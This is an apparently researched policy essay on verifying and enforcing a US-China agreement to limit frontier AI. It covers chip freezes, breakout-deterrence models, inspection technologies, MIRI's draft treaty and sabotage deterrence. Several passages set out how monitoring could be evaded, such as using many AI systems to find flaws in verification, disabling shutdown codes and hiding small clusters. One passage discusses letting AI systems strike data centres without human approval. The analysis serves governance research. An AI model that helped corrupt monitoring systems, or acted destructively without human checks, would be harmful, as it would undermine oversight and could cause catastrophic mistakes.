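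Davidson leans towards states starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, there would be far less unused compute to speed up a takeoff. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* guessed that heavily restricting the supply of compute could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Another noted that holding back algorithms while compute grows makes any later algorithmic breakthrough more powerful.

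Some evidence suggests that fewer chips would also slow software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019. In this model, that growth is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth also halves growth in task length. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a 2019 method for reducing the memory a model needs. Its benefits were not obvious on the small models of the time but became important as models grew. Researchers without large clusters might miss such methods.

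Neither source settles whether a freeze on chips would prevent a takeoff. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which is the kind that supporters of Plan A fear. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes what might happen if a company kept adding AI researchers but no chips. The researchers would increasingly delay one another, so their output would approach a ceiling. In the paper's illustration, the ceiling is about 32 times the starting rate, which would still allow very fast progress. That figure depends heavily on how well researchers can substitute for chips.

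Relying on software would also help covert programmes, since they could copy the improvements. Davidson suggests improving security and favouring algorithms that only work well with large amounts of compute or on specialised hardware. Gan's results support the focus on security. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months, though slower growth would matter more as the pause went on.

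Davidson's best argument is that a freeze on chips is easier to undo than growth in compute. Governments could start building again if the freeze turned out to be a mistake, but if they had let compute grow and then found that they couldn't monitor it, they would have to destroy expensive data centres and factories, which they would be very reluctant to do. Better software is even harder to undo, though, because governments can't make researchers forget an algorithm, and any chips they added later would run the improved software from the first day.

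## What terms could keep an AI agreement stable?

Whether two states freeze their chips or their software, each may still gain by breaking the freeze in secret. Negotiators can make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of detection, leaving more time to respond, reducing the advantage a breakout would bring, making the consequences of discovery worse for the cheater, or increasing the benefits of compliance.

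How much each change helps depends on T, the payoff from a successful breakout. The table shows how long, on average, B could wait for a finding and still deter A. It uses the same payoffs as before and a response window of twelve months, except in the second row.

| Change to the terms | Breakout worth 3.2 | Breakout worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 months | 4.7 months |
| Response window doubled to 24 months | 63 months | 9.5 months |
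| Breakout's gain over complying halved | 57 months | 6.2 months |
| Payoff after discovery cut from 1.0 to 0 | 49 months | 5.8 months |
| Payoff from complying raised from 2.5 to 3.0 | 126 months | 5.3 months |

The comparison is rough because the changes differ in size. It suggests that rewards work well when a breakout would bring a modest advantage, but that both rewards and penalties have little effect when it would bring lasting control over a rival. In that case, B mainly needs faster detection or more time.

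### Checking declared and hidden compute

Inspectors have to verify the computing work that states declare and look for work they don't declare. Baker and colleagues divide each job in two. For a declared model, inspectors check that it came from the data, code and compute its developer reported, and then that it meets the agreement's rules, for example by testing whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. To find undeclared work, inspectors account for all the computing done in known data centres, so that nobody can fit a secret training run between declared jobs. They also look for hidden data centres and large scattered stocks of chips.

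Some of this is possible now or soon. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, how its owner divides it between training and running models, and where the chips are. Compute suits inspection because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it.

Baker and colleagues propose three technical layers of verification, in addition to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Security features inside the chips could log what they do. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips. Sensors such as power meters could measure a data centre's total activity, while inspectors repeat some of the declared jobs on separate chips to check whether the declarations are true and add up to that total. An advantage of taps and sensors is that owners could fit them to existing chips.

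Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so several weak layers can together give a useful chance of detection. If all six worked independently, each would need only about a 6% chance of timely detection to reach the basic 32% threshold, or 35% to reach the 92% needed when a breakout is worth 20. But a cheater could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. If only the other three worked, each would need a 12% chance to reach the lower threshold or 57% to reach the higher one. Those three are also not fully independent, because a small and loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower scheme and the interviews.

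Power meters in declared data centres cannot detect hidden data centres. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory and designing them to resist tampering and to work only within the agreement's rules.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on such hardware, propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. This processor could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work, such as a training run above the limit. In the blocking design, the chips would accept new rules only if all the main states had signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one.

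Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if chips only reported violations than if they blocked them. With reporting alone, a state that learns almost at once that its rival is cheating can use its own unrestricted chips to race. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a flaw can unlock its own chips while its rival's stay restricted, and then refuse to sign any change to the rules. They make an exception for a technology so fast that a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

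They support this with a simple model. Complying is worth 1 and winning a race is worth W. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens in a race with probability d. If the first state to cheat wins the race with probability q, it does better by complying when

W(1 − d)q < 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, q must be below 74%. A cheater would therefore need three-to-one odds of winning. If its rival finds out immediately and restarts, two equal states have about even odds, and the head start is worth much less than it seemed. A state would comply even if it were sure to win the race when d exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is a third in this example. (The paper prints this limit as 1/W, but the condition above gives 1 − 1/W.)

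The argument weakens quickly as winning becomes more valuable. Between equals, fast detection can lower q only to about 50%. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, even instant detection fails to deter cheating once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as complying. If winning were worth eight times as much (T = 20, C = 2.5), the risk of catastrophe from a race would have to exceed 75% to deter cheating. Aarne and Petrie also concede that states would probably prefer conquest by a rival to destruction by AI, so treating the two as equally bad may understate the temptation to race.

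Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only if the two processors agreed. Inspectors could take apart one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. That would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored devices 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10%. A hundred devices are too few for a large training run, though a single one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

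A government could also claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. If every chip needed a licence to run that the states renewed regularly, the states could let the missing chips' licences lapse, which would make a genuine loss much less alarming.

### Limiting what a cheater could build

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to keep any state far from a decisive lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to destroy humanity. Their draft treaty of November 2025 sets these limits on training:

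| Calculations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |
| Above 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

States would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and put it in a declared site. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

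A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations. If a state secretly linked 100 such clusters without losing any speed, they would reach it in 18 days. The draft forbids this, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 5,000 H100s running for three months would do about sixteen times as many calculations as the draft allows, so the treaty would need much finer monitoring.

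The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, inspectors would have to look for clusters 27 times smaller, and a limit of 16 H100s would shrink to less than one. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A research ban would leave a cheater with fewer advances to copy. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible to monitor because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

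The treaty's weak point is the chips that would remain in data centres to run existing AI models. If a state openly seized a million H100-equivalents from its declared sites, it could do 10^27 calculations in about four weeks. Scher and colleagues think that if the chips and factories were gone, a state might need a decade or more to break out, but they accept the risk to make the treaty easier to sign. They rely on sanctions and, if those fail, on other states disrupting the project. Putting the chips in a few known places would make disruption easier.

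Scher and colleagues think that a pause by only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. The draft assumes that states stop before AI can do much of the research on AI. Once it can, inspectors have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI already does a growing share of that research, so this assumption may be out of date before any government considers the draft.

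### Paying states to comply

Under MIRI's draft, only members could own or run the restricted chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a larger offer, in which other countries would follow the plan's rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth they produce.

These offers should work best on countries that could not win a race anyway. They have little to gain from a breakout, so even a modest reward may outweigh that gain. The United States or China might hope for lasting control, and the table at the start of this section suggests that a reward of the same size would do little to deter either from a breakout. It could still persuade the leader to sign, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer concessions to a leader that would otherwise expect to win.

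A reward deters cheating only if a country caught cheating would lose it. Members could cut off a cheater's access to AI models running in someone else's data centre, but they could not take back a published algorithm, and they could take back a data centre on the cheater's own soil only by force. Sharing algorithms or data centres would also add to a country's latent capacity to develop advanced AI itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and Iran's enrichment plants show how close to a bomb that technology can bring a country.

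The reward also has to arrive. Iraq had little reason to cooperate with inspectors once it believed that sanctions would stay whatever it did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage can restrain states even without a treaty. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and think the leading powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

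Sabotage as a punishment has the same limits as any other penalty. If a breakout is worth 20 to A, reducing A's payoff after discovery from 1.0 to 0 lowers the deterrence threshold only from 92% to 88%. Lowering it to 32% would require B to leave A with −35, a loss fourteen times as large as the value of complying.

Sabotage is more useful for stopping a breakout than for punishing one. B may need months to restart its own programme if it chooses to race, but it can sabotage A's project at any point before the work is finished, as Israel did when it bombed Syria's reactor. The threat of sabotage can therefore lengthen the response window, which is the change that helps most when the prize is large.

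But B has to know where the project is, and a covert programme is designed to hide its location. B may also be wrong about a suspected site. American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, but inspectors found no reactor or plutonium plant there. Even a justified strike on a data centre near a rival's capital could start a war.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

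Plan A tries to make the same threat less likely to cause a war. Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would build its new data centres in a country next to China, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, though the owners would presumably destroy their chips first. The new chips would also need regular codes from the rival government to keep working. Kokotajlo calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, and recommends using both methods in case one fails.

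In his Forethought essay, Davidson doubts that this would stop a cheater for three reasons. The first is that detection may be too slow. After years of growth in compute, a takeoff might be over in days or less. Even if the rival noticed it halfway through, the cheater could copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing the data centres. Kokotajlo proposes publishing the records of AI research as it happens, so that rival companies and governments can all look for violations. Monthly inspections would leave a cheater a month to act between visits. Publishing is a good solution as long as the records are true, but Davidson expects a cheater to begin by corrupting the monitoring system, perhaps by using millions of AI systems to search it for flaws. Davidson suggests that AI developers everywhere train their models to refuse such work.

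His second objection is that destroying the data centres could be slow. A cheater could fly in troops to defend its data centres and secretly disable the shutdown codes. Davidson suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country and its surroundings. That helps less with three powers than with two. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach.

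Davidson worries most about his third objection, that the injured state would not carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would strike in return. Fear of losing its own data centres would likewise stop China from destroying American ones. The factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the cheater could soon rebuild. China might also end up further behind. Under Plan A it would have about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as many of the old chips that each side keeps in storage, which would survive the destruction.

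Kokotajlo replies that a government that destroys data centres is meant to suffer enormous losses, so that none does it over a tariff. A government would accept those losses only to stop something worse, and would handle lesser violations by ordinary diplomacy. Suppose China would lose a third of everything it values by destroying the data centres, but would remove the danger completely. It should then go ahead only if it thought the American project had more than a one-in-three chance of ruining China. A careful cheater would try to keep the apparent danger below that level.

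Kokotajlo concedes this could happen. In his example, a new American president lets companies start AI systems improving themselves after some real progress on safety, and other governments decide it will probably be fine. He still thinks the world would be safer than in today's race, because it would have had several slower years to prepare. He may be right, but limiting hardware, as Davidson proposes, would also buy time, and it wouldn't depend on this threat. Kokotajlo calls it "a very reasonable alternative plan".

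Davidson's remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat believable but remove the chance to check an alarm. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be almost a 10% chance that it would destroy much of the world economy by mistake within a decade.

### What inspectors would learn

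Inspectors at a data centre may see valuable models, training data and methods, as well as military or intelligence work on the same chips. They could also learn how to break into the site or attack it. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could read all the code and data for a monitored training run but could not take any storage devices away. This protects a large model better than an algorithm, which an expert could remember.

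MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way for inspectors to check AI chips' calculations without reading them. Network taps record what the chips send one another, and the system stores a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Inspectors choose records at random, and a computer with no outside connection repeats those calculations and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The inspectors need to see only the result of the comparison.

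If 1% of the records were false, a random check of 300 would find at least one false record 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, the same chance of finding one would require checking about 3,000. The method therefore suits large training runs, which leave many records. MIRI's second choice is zero-knowledge proofs, which are not yet mature enough. They are a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

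This could greatly affect whether states accept inspections. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal was possible when perfect monitoring added 3 to B's conflict payoff, but one became possible when it added only 1. However, the monitoring equipment could be used for spying, so each side would want to examine it closely. They would have good reason to, because the CIA used earlier inspections in Iraq to spy.

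Privacy methods help far less with the search for hidden chips. If B suspects that a military base contains a data centre, somebody has to look inside, because a sealed computer at a declared site cannot reveal what is in the base. Privacy methods also cannot hide the locations of declared sites, and Plan A depends on the rival being able to seize those sites.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that research done now could reduce the cost of later agreements and the security worries they raise. It predicts that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would meet much more political resistance.

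### What governments have agreed so far

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first made no matching statement. Before the two presidents met again in September, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged them to issue a joint statement on AI after the meeting. The two countries set up the talks in September.

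In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former American diplomat recalls that China suspended several military, police and climate dialogues after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. Other dialogues formally existed but went unused in a crisis. An AI agreement that relied on regular inspections would have to survive such political disputes, because a government that suspended its rival's inspections over Taiwan would also gain time to cheat.

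The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with something smaller, such as exchanging methods for testing whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control. Neither side would have to give up any AI development, so neither would gain much by cheating. For the same reason, a successful exchange would not show that either side would keep to a limit that held back its AI development.

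Researchers from the US and China have gone further than their governments. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, set out three complementary ways to check a claim about AI, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers want the two countries to develop these tools in a way both can trust. They say the methods are not equally mature and still need testing with governments and companies.

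On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The independent checks could become a way to verify compliance, but a promise to keep humans in control is much harder to check than a limit on training, because governments can disagree in good faith about what control means.

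None of these efforts has yet produced a limit on AI development for the United States or China to violate in secret. To agree on one, the two countries would have to decide which training and research to forbid, who may search undeclared sites, and how much evidence justifies a response. They would also have to decide how soon each may restart its own work when it suspects the other of cheating, since getting proof could take longer than the breakout itself.
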